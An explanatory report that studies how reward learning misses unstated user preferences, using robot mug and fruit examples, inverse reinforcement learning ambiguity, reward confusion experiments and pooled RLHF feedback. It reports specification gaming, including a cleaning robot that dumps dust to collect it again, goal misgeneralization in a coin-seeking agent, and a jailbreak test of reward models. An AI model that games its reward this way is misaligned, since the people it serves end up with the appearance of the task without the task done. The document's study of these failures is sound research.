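# Hidden preferences in a stated task: how a learned system can do what it was asked and still violate what the user wanted

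## What does a stated task leave out?

A hidden preference is something a person wants from a task but leaves out of the request. Hidden preferences matter for any machine that learns its behaviour from examples or scores, because it has only the stated task to work from, which is the words, code or examples that its designer or user supplied. The full reward is everything the person wants, whether stated or not. The gap between the stated task and the full reward is easy to see with household robots, because household requests are short and households differ in what they want.

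Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a robot that is trained in a factory and then put to work in someone's home. The owner tells it "get my mug", and the robot crashes. It saw ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, but the owner's mug is glass. The obvious repair is for the designer to train the robot to handle glass mugs with the same movements that work for ceramic mugs of about the same size and shape.

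That repair is right if the owner counts the glass object as a mug. But the owner may think of a glass vessel as a cup. In that case, material determines which object the owner means, even though the owner didn't mention it. The robot should then leave the glass object and look for a mug elsewhere, or report that it found none. A robot with the designer's repair will instead successfully deliver the wrong object.

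### Policies, rewards and features

At any moment the robot is in some state, which includes the positions of its joints and the objects around it. A policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function scores states or actions by how much someone wants them.

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) compares two ways for a robot to learn a task from a person. Both can start from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing the task. In imitation learning, the robot learns a policy that copies the person's actions, but not why the person acted that way. This requires no model of the person, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and transfers poorly to new conditions. In reward learning, the robot infers the reward function behind the actions, then looks for behaviour that scores well. Comparisons, corrections and words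 can also serve as evidence. An inferred reward can transfer better, but learning it requires assumptions about how people behave and a lot of data.

Reward learning commonly describes a state by its features, meaning measurable aspects such as an object's material or its distance from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a common form of reward, a weighted sum of features:

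R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is the weight the person gives it. The score of the whole run is the sum of R(s) over all the states the robot passes through. In one of their simulations, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and four features count: the distance from a laptop, the height above the table, the distance from a person, and how upright the cup stays. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are also in the scene, but their features have weight zero.

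In this notation, a hidden preference is a non-zero weight in the user's reward that the stated task does not express. In a toy version of the mug example, an object scores 1 for being mug-shaped, plus w if it is made of glass. For an owner with w = 0, a mug-shaped glass object scores 1, the same as a ceramic mug. For an owner with w = −1, it scores 0, the same as bringing back nothing. The request "get my mug" does not specify w, so it does not distinguish between the two owners.

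A single weight on a feature often cannot capture what a person wants. In the study for *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), participants wrote down how they wanted a robot's hand to behave near a stove. Several wanted it farther away the hotter the stove was. One agreed, except when the hand held a spatula. Another described a circle around the stove and cared little about what happened outside it. A weight on distance can express "farther is better" but not a circle or an exception for spatulas, so a designer may choose the right feature and still get the preference wrong.

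### A changed scene and a different wish

Peng and colleagues write R for the reward function on which the designers trained the policy, and R′ for the one the user holds when the robot is at work. Deployment can differ from training in two ways. In a state shift, the robot meets a scene unlike those it was trained on, perhaps because an object has a new colour or material, or a cat has wandered into view. In a reward shift, R′ differs from R, so the user wants a different outcome from the one that training rewarded. The word "shift" is slightly misleading here, because the user may have wanted that outcome from the start.

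Their second example isolates the reward shift. The stated task is "get the fruit", but the designers trained the policy only on "get the apples", and the user would be happy with any fruit. Crossing the two kinds of shift gives four situations, each with its own right behaviour:

| What is in the kitchen | The user wants apples only (R′ = R) | The user wants any fruit (R′ ≠ R) |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, as in training | Bring an apple | Bring an apple |
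| Oranges and no apples | Bring nothing | Bring an orange |

As long as the kitchen has apples, the robot should do the same thing for both users. The difference between them starts to matter when the oranges arrive. A reward shift can therefore go unnoticed until a state shift exposes it, which is also why the question is hard to settle from training data.

If the factory rewarded the robot for bringing any mug-shaped object, the owner who excludes glass has a narrower preference than the one the robot was trained on. The user who accepts any fruit has a wider preference than the robot's training reflected. A stated task may therefore leave out a tolerance as easily as a restriction, and a robot that becomes more cautious whenever it is in doubt will disappoint the user who would gladly have taken an orange.

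Peng and colleagues treat both shifts as unknown to the user as well as to the policy. Although R′ is the user's own reward, the user never saw R and so cannot know there is a difference to report.

### Relevance belongs to a user and a task

A feature is task-relevant for a user if changing it should change what the system does, and task-irrelevant otherwise. Relevance therefore depends on both the user and the task. In one test environment built by Peng and colleagues, an agent moves across a small grid towards a coloured goal. The colour is irrelevant if the reward is "go to any goal" and relevant if it is "go to the yellow goal", even though the grid, the agent and the range of colours are the same. Relevance can also change when the same user sets a different task. A robot's owner may be happy to drink coffee from anything, but still want the glass out of a toddler's reach when the robot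 sets the table.

Even when a feature looks universally important, whether it matters depends on the person and the task. A stock example in the field is a robot that carries boxes across a room with a vase in its path. Almost everyone wants the vase intact. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, and that those patients may care about it a great deal if it is sacred to them. "Irrelevant feature" therefore means a feature that does not matter to a particular person in a particular task.

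Peng and colleagues tested whether people judge relevance in this way. They gave 20 participants a series of simulated tasks and, in a randomly chosen half of the cases, worded the goal so that a changed object or a new distractor mattered. On those tasks participants correctly rejected behaviour aimed at the wrong kind of object 79% of the time, and their answers differed significantly from those on matching tasks where the change did not matter. Peng and colleagues take this as confirmation that people hold preferences which the task definition may under-specify. But the experimenters gave each participant the goal in words ("go to the blue object"), so the result supports the weaker claim that people can work out what matters relative to a stated goal. Answers like those about the stove, where participants wrote down their own wishes, are better evidence of whether people bring unstated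 goals of their own.

### Why the detail goes unstated

Users rarely hold a detail back on purpose. In a pilot study with five people, Peng and colleagues asked which features of a task mattered, without showing any behaviour for comparison, and none of the five identified the right set at a rate above chance. Two listed too many features because they could not tell what would affect the robot and wanted to be safe. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object "on the blue pan", they named the target's colour but forgot its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and it did not occur to them that the robot might one day face a blue object of another kind. Five people are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but it is recognisable, since the alternatives that would make the detail worth mentioning are absent when the user describes the task.

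Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract, which economists regard as almost always incomplete. For example, an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover what happens if there is a hurricane. Some gaps arise because the parties cannot think of every circumstance, others because thinking and drafting take more effort than they seem worth, and others because nobody can describe the condition in terms that a court could check. Each has a counterpart in reward design. For the last, it is a wish that engineers do not yet know how to turn into a workable reward. Designers may also leave a gap deliberately and plan to fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to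 language models, for which a complete contract would need the right score for every possible pair of input and output.

People nevertheless work under incomplete contracts every day. Someone paid per box will walk around the vase, because law, custom, reputation and conscience add terms that the contract omits. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observed that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so a system may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that "move the box" also fails to rule out scratching furniture and colliding with people.

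A system that followed shared norms would be much less likely to damage the vase. Those norms would help much less with the mug, because no custom settles whether a glass vessel counts as a mug. A sensible human helper who had never met the owner might well bring the wrong object too.

### Three other ways to disappoint the user

If a robot is carrying the right glass across the kitchen and drops it because the glass is wet, its grip has failed, but it has not violated a hidden preference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term "capability generalization failure" for a model that is not capable of pursuing the intended goal in new conditions. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the model remains competent but pursues something else. For example, the game-playing agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) could still get through unfamiliar levels but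 no longer aimed for the coin. A policy that violates a hidden preference is also competent, but it fails because the specification left something out, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the designers specified the goal correctly.

By this division, the crash in the mug story is simply an inability. The hidden preference matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether the robot should learn to treat glass like ceramic. In the method that Peng and colleagues built on this example, the user makes that decision, with a successful run shown alongside the failed one for comparison.

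Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is harder to separate from a hidden preference. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Bobu recounts the standard household case, in which a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects tips the dust out and sweeps it up again, earning an excellent score while leaving the floor dirty. By contrast, a robot that breaks the vase does deliver the boxes, but it damages something the objective never covered.

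The distinction is not sharp. Bobu traces the dust trick to features missing from the reward, including not adding dust to the floor, and Amodei and colleagues attribute both kinds of trouble to a wrong objective function. In practice, they differ in who can spot the failure. Any designer who watches the sweeping robot for a minute can see that something is wrong, but can't tell from watching a robot deliver a glass whether this owner calls it a mug.

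In the remaining case, the user states a preference and the system violates it. For example, an owner asks for a mug and tells the robot to keep away from the stove, but the robot carries the mug past the burners. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in simulation. It gave robot policies a task such as "put the mug on the table" with an explicit preference, such as turning the handle outward, and scored whether they completed the task separately from how well they satisfied the preference. The strongest of the six policies tested, π0.5, completed 97.5% of tasks with a preference about the path of movement and 100% of those with a preference about how to handle the object, but its average satisfaction scores were only about 24% and 25%, respectively.

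These figures show a competent policy disregarding preferences that were all stated in its prompt, so they do not measure hidden preferences. Li and colleagues partly remedied the problem by fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences, after which it reached satisfaction scores of 85% and 77% in familiar layouts but only 43% and 27% in unfamiliar ones. They had to know each preference in advance, both to produce the demonstrations and to score the result.

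## Why can the training data not show which details matter?

When nobody has written a preference down, the natural place to look for it is the behaviour the robot learns from, since people act on wishes they never put into words. But the same behaviour usually fits many different wishes.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied this problem in a general form. Inverse reinforcement learning is a form of reward learning that assumes the observed policy is the best one and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that qualify and found that the set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that a reward function must meet:

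(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a contains those for action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each row of the inequality requires that, from one state, following the policy brings at least as much long-run reward as taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

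Observed behaviour therefore shows only that one option is at least as good as another. Many reward functions fit these comparisons. The function that is zero everywhere always fits, because it gives every behaviour the same reward and so makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that favour the reward function which best separates the observed policy from worse ones.

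### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which would lead to the same choices in any environment.

A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

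R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. If the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hallway 0, then, ignoring the discount, the robot gains 10 when it enters the kitchen and loses 10 when it leaves, so it gains nothing overall by going in and out. With the discount, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot cannot change where it started, so these rewards don't change how its options rank. Any change other than shaping and rescaling may alter the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

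According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), when a learner watches an expert in one environment, the expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also undetermined in situations the expert has no chance of reaching.

If the person always acts optimally, the data determine even less about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimal policy is consistent with any reward that makes the same actions optimal in each state. The other actions must be worse, but they can be worse by any amount. Someone who always walks round the stove reveals that the direct route is worse for them, but not whether it is slightly worse or intolerable.

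Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues say it is not a problem when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. For example, if a robot only has to act optimally in the environment where it observed an optimal policy, it can use any of these reward functions, because the same actions are optimal under all of them.

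This reassurance does not carry over to a new environment. Suppose that lifting a mug in the factory succeeds nine times in ten. One reward function gives 1 for a successful lift and −9 for a drop, while another gives 0 for both. The expected reward of lifting is 0 under each, so choices based on expected reward cannot distinguish them. In a home where half the lifts fail, the expected rewards become −4 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with data of this kind, the learned reward of an action can have any expected value in the new environment wherever the probabilities of the action's outcomes have changed. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome, and this particular ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the state and the action.

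### The mug in numbers

In the mug example, the robot can go wrong even if its grip doesn't change. Suppose each metre walked loses the robot 1 point, the owner gives ceramic a bonus of b, and every object in the factory is ceramic.

| Place | Object | Distance | Score if b = 0 | Score if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Ceramic mug | 1 m | −1 | 4 |
| Factory | Ceramic mug | 3 m | −3 | 2 |
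| Home | Glass vessel | 1 m | −1 | −1 |
| Home | Ceramic mug | 3 m | −3 | 2 |

In the factory, the nearer mug scores 2 points higher with either bonus. At home, the glass vessel scores higher if the bonus is 0 (−1 against −3), and the ceramic mug scores higher if the bonus is 5 (2 against −1). The choice switches at b = 2, which is the penalty for the extra walk.

Ng and Russell's heuristic cannot distinguish between the two bonuses, because the nearer factory mug leads by the same margin under both. A rule favoring small weights would select b = 0 and send the robot to the glass vessel, but that choice would come from the rule rather than the owner's behavior.

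Allowing for human error does not help either. A common model assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. For the two factory mugs, the model gives

P(nearer mug) = exp(β(b − 1)) / [exp(β(b − 1)) + exp(β(b − 3))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

The bonus b cancels out, so a learner that starts out assigning equal probability to b = 0 and b = 5 will still do so after a million factory demonstrations.

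### Features that never vary and features that vary together

Material is ambiguous in this example because it never varied. A feature can also be ambiguous because it always varied together with another one. Suppose the factory holds white ceramic mugs and grey steel mugs, and people take the white ceramic ones even when they are farther away. These choices show a preference, but not whether it is for the colour or the material. Giving ceramic 5 points and white 0 leads to the same factory choices as giving ceramic 0 and white 5. The two scorings would lead to different choices in a home with a brown ceramic mug and a white steel one.

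*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a condition that covers both cases. Let x be the list of an option's feature values, and let v be any weighting of those features. If v·x is the same for every option, a person's choices among the options may never reveal the reward along v. In the factory with only ceramic mugs, v can be the ceramic feature alone, which equals 1 for every object. In the factory with two kinds of mug, v can be "ceramic minus white", which equals 0 for every object.

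An engineer with a list of features can easily find one that never changed. Features that vary together are harder to notice, because a learner that relies on the wrong one will still make good predictions as long as new data resemble the old. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this error reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. The coin-collecting agent from the previous section made a similar mistake. The coin always lay to the right during training, so running right worked just as well as seeking the coin.

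### High accuracy with the wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how badly such confusion can affect behaviour. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known "true" reward. The researchers generated runs of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy, then compared runs in pairs and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained a neural network to predict these labels, used the network as the reward for training a new policy, and scored that policy on the true reward.

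| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (52,326 training pairs) | Success with 780 pairs | Success with 7,140 pairs | Success with 52,326 pairs | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward networks nearly always picked the better of two new runs, yet the policies trained on them did poorly. This was because the learned rewards were wrong, not because the policies were poorly optimised. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored about 45 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only about 3.

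In the feeding task, almost every training run approached the mouth from the front, so the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's nearly always had the same sign. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference instead of a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling behind the head. The resulting policy moved the spoon towards the head and even past it. In the reaching task, faster joint movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the resulting policy folded the arm and spun it very fast.

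Removing irrelevant features from the network's input drastically improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding because, as with the wishes about the stove, having the right feature was not enough. The spoon's position relative to the mouth matters in that task, but the network had learned the wrong function of that position.

Leaving out a relevant feature was worse. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward otherwise worked, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the network, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the robot could feed someone without that information. But without it, the network could not learn from the comparisons that the food mattered.

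These were simulations with computer-generated labels, and the researchers averaged the results over only three training runs. The labels reflected the whole true reward, so the simulated user withheld no preference. The confusion still arose because of which situations the runs happened to cover.

### What varied environments can settle

The obvious remedy is to observe the person in scenes where the confused features do not occur together. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the choice of units, cannot be removed but does no harm. Experimental ambiguity remains because the observed scenes did not test the difference, and a suitable set of environments can eliminate it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise found that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward, but that behaviour in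 sufficiently different environments can help to identify it.

Amin, Jiang and Singh's repeated inverse reinforcement learning problem is close to the problem of hidden preferences. The same person faces a series of tasks and wants to maximise θ* + R in each one. R is the reward for the stated task, such as parking a car, and θ* is what the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. This report calls θ* + R the full reward. The learner knows R and has to find θ*.

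If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ* quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the mug example, suppose the ceramic bonus lies between 0 and 10. The robot asks for a demonstration in a room where the ceramic mug is 5 m farther away than the glass vessel. If the owner fetches the glass vessel, the bonus is at most 5, and the next room should have a gap of 2.5 m. Ten demonstrations narrow the range to about 0.01. The formal result is stronger because each demonstration in its construction tests every state at once. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are.

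A household robot cannot usually rearrange its owner's life in this way, so the authors also analysed tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a multi-dimensional oval, that contains every θ* still in play, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, after which the robot fits a smaller one round the rest. With d features, the total number of mistakes is at most

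2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For four features and a tolerance of 0.1, with rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, this comes to about 175 mistakes. That is a worst-case figure, but when the tasks are chosen adversarially, any algorithm's mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The bound also limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but not when it makes them. As long as tasks repeat, the robot can copy earlier demonstrations and do everything right without learning θ*. It may work for years without a mistake, then make its first mistake about glass when a glass vessel appears. The analysis assumes that θ* stays the same and belongs to one person, so it does not cover data pooled from users who disagree.

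*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching algorithm that first selects environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then selects low-effort feedback within them. With the same feedback budget, it produced rewards that led to substantially better behaviour in unseen environments than spreading the teaching uniformly. But machine teaching assumes a teacher who knows the target reward and picks examples to convey it. An owner who has never thought about glass mugs would not know to pick a room that contains one, and even a teacher who cares about a feature may neglect it while demonstrating.

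It also matters whose choices the varied scenes record. With the designer's repair from the mug story, the data would identify a ceramic bonus of 0, but the owner's bonus could still be 5.

### Would more data help?

More data of the same kind cannot show whether a feature matters if it never varied, or which of two features matters if they always varied together. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity, though how much depends on the type of feedback. In their example, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration implies that the behaviour shown is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did better because they can rank behaviours that a good demonstrator would never show.

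Comparisons have a limit even in the ideal case that Skalse and colleagues consider, where a person whose errors follow a known pattern makes infinitely many comparisons between all possible pieces of behaviour. These would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment, but not of anything that cannot. Comparisons from a factory without glass would therefore not determine the reward of picking up a glass mug.

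When features usually but not always vary together, more data can help, but Tien and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't help reliably. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in the feeding task, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in the reaching task. In a fourth task, where a simulated robot had to run, the larger datasets did produce a roughly correct reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple, with a true reward that depended almost entirely on forward speed.

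They also tried collecting data where the learned reward went wrong. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled comparisons among these runs and with the earlier ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy, but performance remained poor. This was a preliminary test of one procedure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system will correct itself once it starts to gather data from its own behaviour.

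Whether the training data can show which details matter depends on the combinations of features they cover. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a precise condition for a person who scores what they see by adding up features. The ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations the person judges can be added and scaled to produce every combination possible in the environment. A few well-chosen scenes can meet this condition even when a million similar ones do not. But the result assumes that the learner knows how the person perceives the features, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses.

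A learner can also estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations instead of picking one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe a shift in the field towards this approach in *Offline Inverse RL*. For the mug, that set would contain every value of b, and the robot could work out that its choice at home depends on whether b is above or below 2, but only if material were one of its features. If its designers recorded only shape and distance, the glass vessel would look like an ordinary mug 1 m away, and every reward function in the set would favour it over the ceramic mug as long as walking reduced the reward.

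## What happens when users mean different things by the same words?

If the designers record material, and the factory stocks glass and ceramic vessels in every position, the demonstrations could show how much material matters to the person who gives them. But a manufacturer usually trains one robot for many households, and the next owner may use the word "mug" differently.

### How people name things

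In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels with different proportions and recorded what they called them. According to *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), he found that the boundary between cups and bowls varied from person to person, and that people disagreed more about odd vessels than about typical ones. A factory that stocks mostly typical mugs therefore has the objects least likely to reveal a disagreement. Context also mattered. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a Université Sorbonne Nouvelle course handout that reproduces Labov's graphs, notes that a vessel with food in it becomes a bowl.

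The boundaries between words' meanings also vary across languages, which is another reason two people in one household may use a word differently. Pavlenko and Malt (2010), in *Kitchen Russian*, compared the Russian names that early, childhood and late Russian–English bilinguals gave common household objects with the names native speakers gave them.

Marti and colleagues tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each one a target word, either an animal such as "finch" or an American politician. Participants then saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target. Each pair appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time.

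The researchers then grouped participants who answered alike, using a statistical model that favours few groups and allows for inconsistent answers. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, gave similar counts. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery, for example, but split over whether they are graceful.

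These counts do not measure how often two people would fetch different objects. People can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still point to the same birds when someone asks for penguins. Labov's task is closer to the mug problem because his participants had to decide which name applied to a drawing.

The more useful finding for robot designers is that people expect most others to agree with them, even when almost nobody does. On every question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds when actual agreement was anywhere from about 0% to 80%. If a robot's owner and its designer both expect this agreement, the owner has no reason to add "and I don't count glass", and the designer has no reason to check.

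People differ in their household preferences as well as in what they mean by household words. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults, asking each what a robot should do about 74 to 85 chores. Agreement between pairs of participants, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One person was happy for the robot to mix the batter for a birthday cake, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it alone. Five people cannot represent older adults in general, but the result makes it hard to assume that one set of household rules would suit most of them.

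### What one reward model does with the disagreement

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in the robot-arm experiments of Tien and colleagues, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a policy on its scores. They usually pool the comparisons without giving the reward model any information about who made each one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the person's identity, the day of the week, and the criterion the person was judging by.

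The standard reward model assigns a score û(a) to each option a. It uses the model of human error from the previous section with β = 1, so the predicted probability that a person chooses a over b is σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This allows for mistakes but assumes that everyone has the same underlying scores. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the assumption is false, the model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average of p(a, b) over the alternatives b. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule.

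The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the model can give any option any score, with a small penalty on large scores to ensure a single best fit. Leaving out the penalty, the best fit satisfies

Σ σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

for every option a, where both sums run over the other options b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for option a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, an option with more actual wins must have a higher score. Adding the penalty leaves this order unchanged.

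In the mug example, suppose 60% of owners count the glass vessel as a mug and rank it first, the ceramic mug second and having nothing third. The other 40% rank ceramic first, having nothing second and glass third. Glass beats ceramic in 60% of comparisons and beats having nothing in 60%, so its win shares add up to 1.2. Ceramic beats glass in 40% and having nothing in 100%, for a total of 1.4. Having nothing beats glass in 40% and never beats ceramic, for a total of 0.4. The pooled model therefore ranks ceramic first, although 60% of owners prefer glass.

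Solving the equations for this example shows how the model arrives at its ranking:

| Comparison | Actual share of choices | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Glass over ceramic | 60% | 42% |
| Glass over nothing | 60% | 78% |
| Ceramic over nothing | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every option's total right but all three comparisons wrong. More data from the same owners would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

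Which object the robot brings also depends on which pairs the designers choose to compare, a choice they may treat as a detail of data collection. If they never offer "nothing", glass wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If they offer it but nine in ten comparisons are between glass and ceramic, glass still wins.

Owners who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer nothing to ceramic, ceramic's total would fall to 0.8 and the total for nothing would rise to 1.0, leaving glass first with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, so people who supply feedback to a pooled model have one too.

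### Is the pooled answer wrong?

Ceramic could be a reasonable choice for this group, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of owners rank glass last. Whether ceramic is better overall depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons do not record.

Suppose the larger group values glass at 10, ceramic at 9 and nothing at 0, while the smaller group values ceramic at 10, nothing at 1 and glass at 0. If it makes sense to average values across people, ceramic beats glass by 9.4 to 6. Now suppose the larger group values ceramic at only 1, and the smaller group has only weak preferences, valuing ceramic at 10, nothing at 9.5 and glass at 9. Glass then wins by 9.6 to 4.6. Each group ranks the options the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are also the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no procedure that turns such comparisons into a single set of scores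 can always recover the order of the averages.

Pooling does recover that order when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. This means that the variation it adds to each option's value is independent of the variation in the others and follows the same distribution, and that near-ties are possible. Both sets of values for the mug example break this condition. In the first, the groups differ much more over glass than over ceramic, but pooling still happens to get the order right. In the second, they differ much more over ceramic, and pooling wrongly ranks it above glass.

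The pooled answer can be clearly worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from the feedback of its users, 80% of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives the others of information they need to afford college.

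### Giving each option a range of scores

One remedy is to keep the disagreement in the model. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the model assumes that

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

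where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution for glass would warn the designers that something they had not recorded affects how people judge it.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people judged half of the pairs of chatbot replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's data did not include which criterion applied. To measure the effect of this missing information, the researchers computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 can therefore result from either one criterion or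 two, depending on the version, so designers need a comparable dataset without the suspected disagreement to interpret it.

They then used the distributions to make the model more cautious. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of the prompts. Scoring each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, in the version with fixed scores, lowered this to 13.4%. The improvement depended on the change in scoring, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful reply for 32.1% of the prompts when it used average scores. With the cautious scoring, accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

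This method works without input from a new user, but it doesn't learn that user's preferences. A robot that used the bottom of each distribution would avoid the glass vessel in every home, including those of the 60% of users who like it best. That may be a sensible default where a mistake would be dangerous. For mugs, it is too cautious, as it was when the fruit lover didn't get an orange.

### Learning which user is asking

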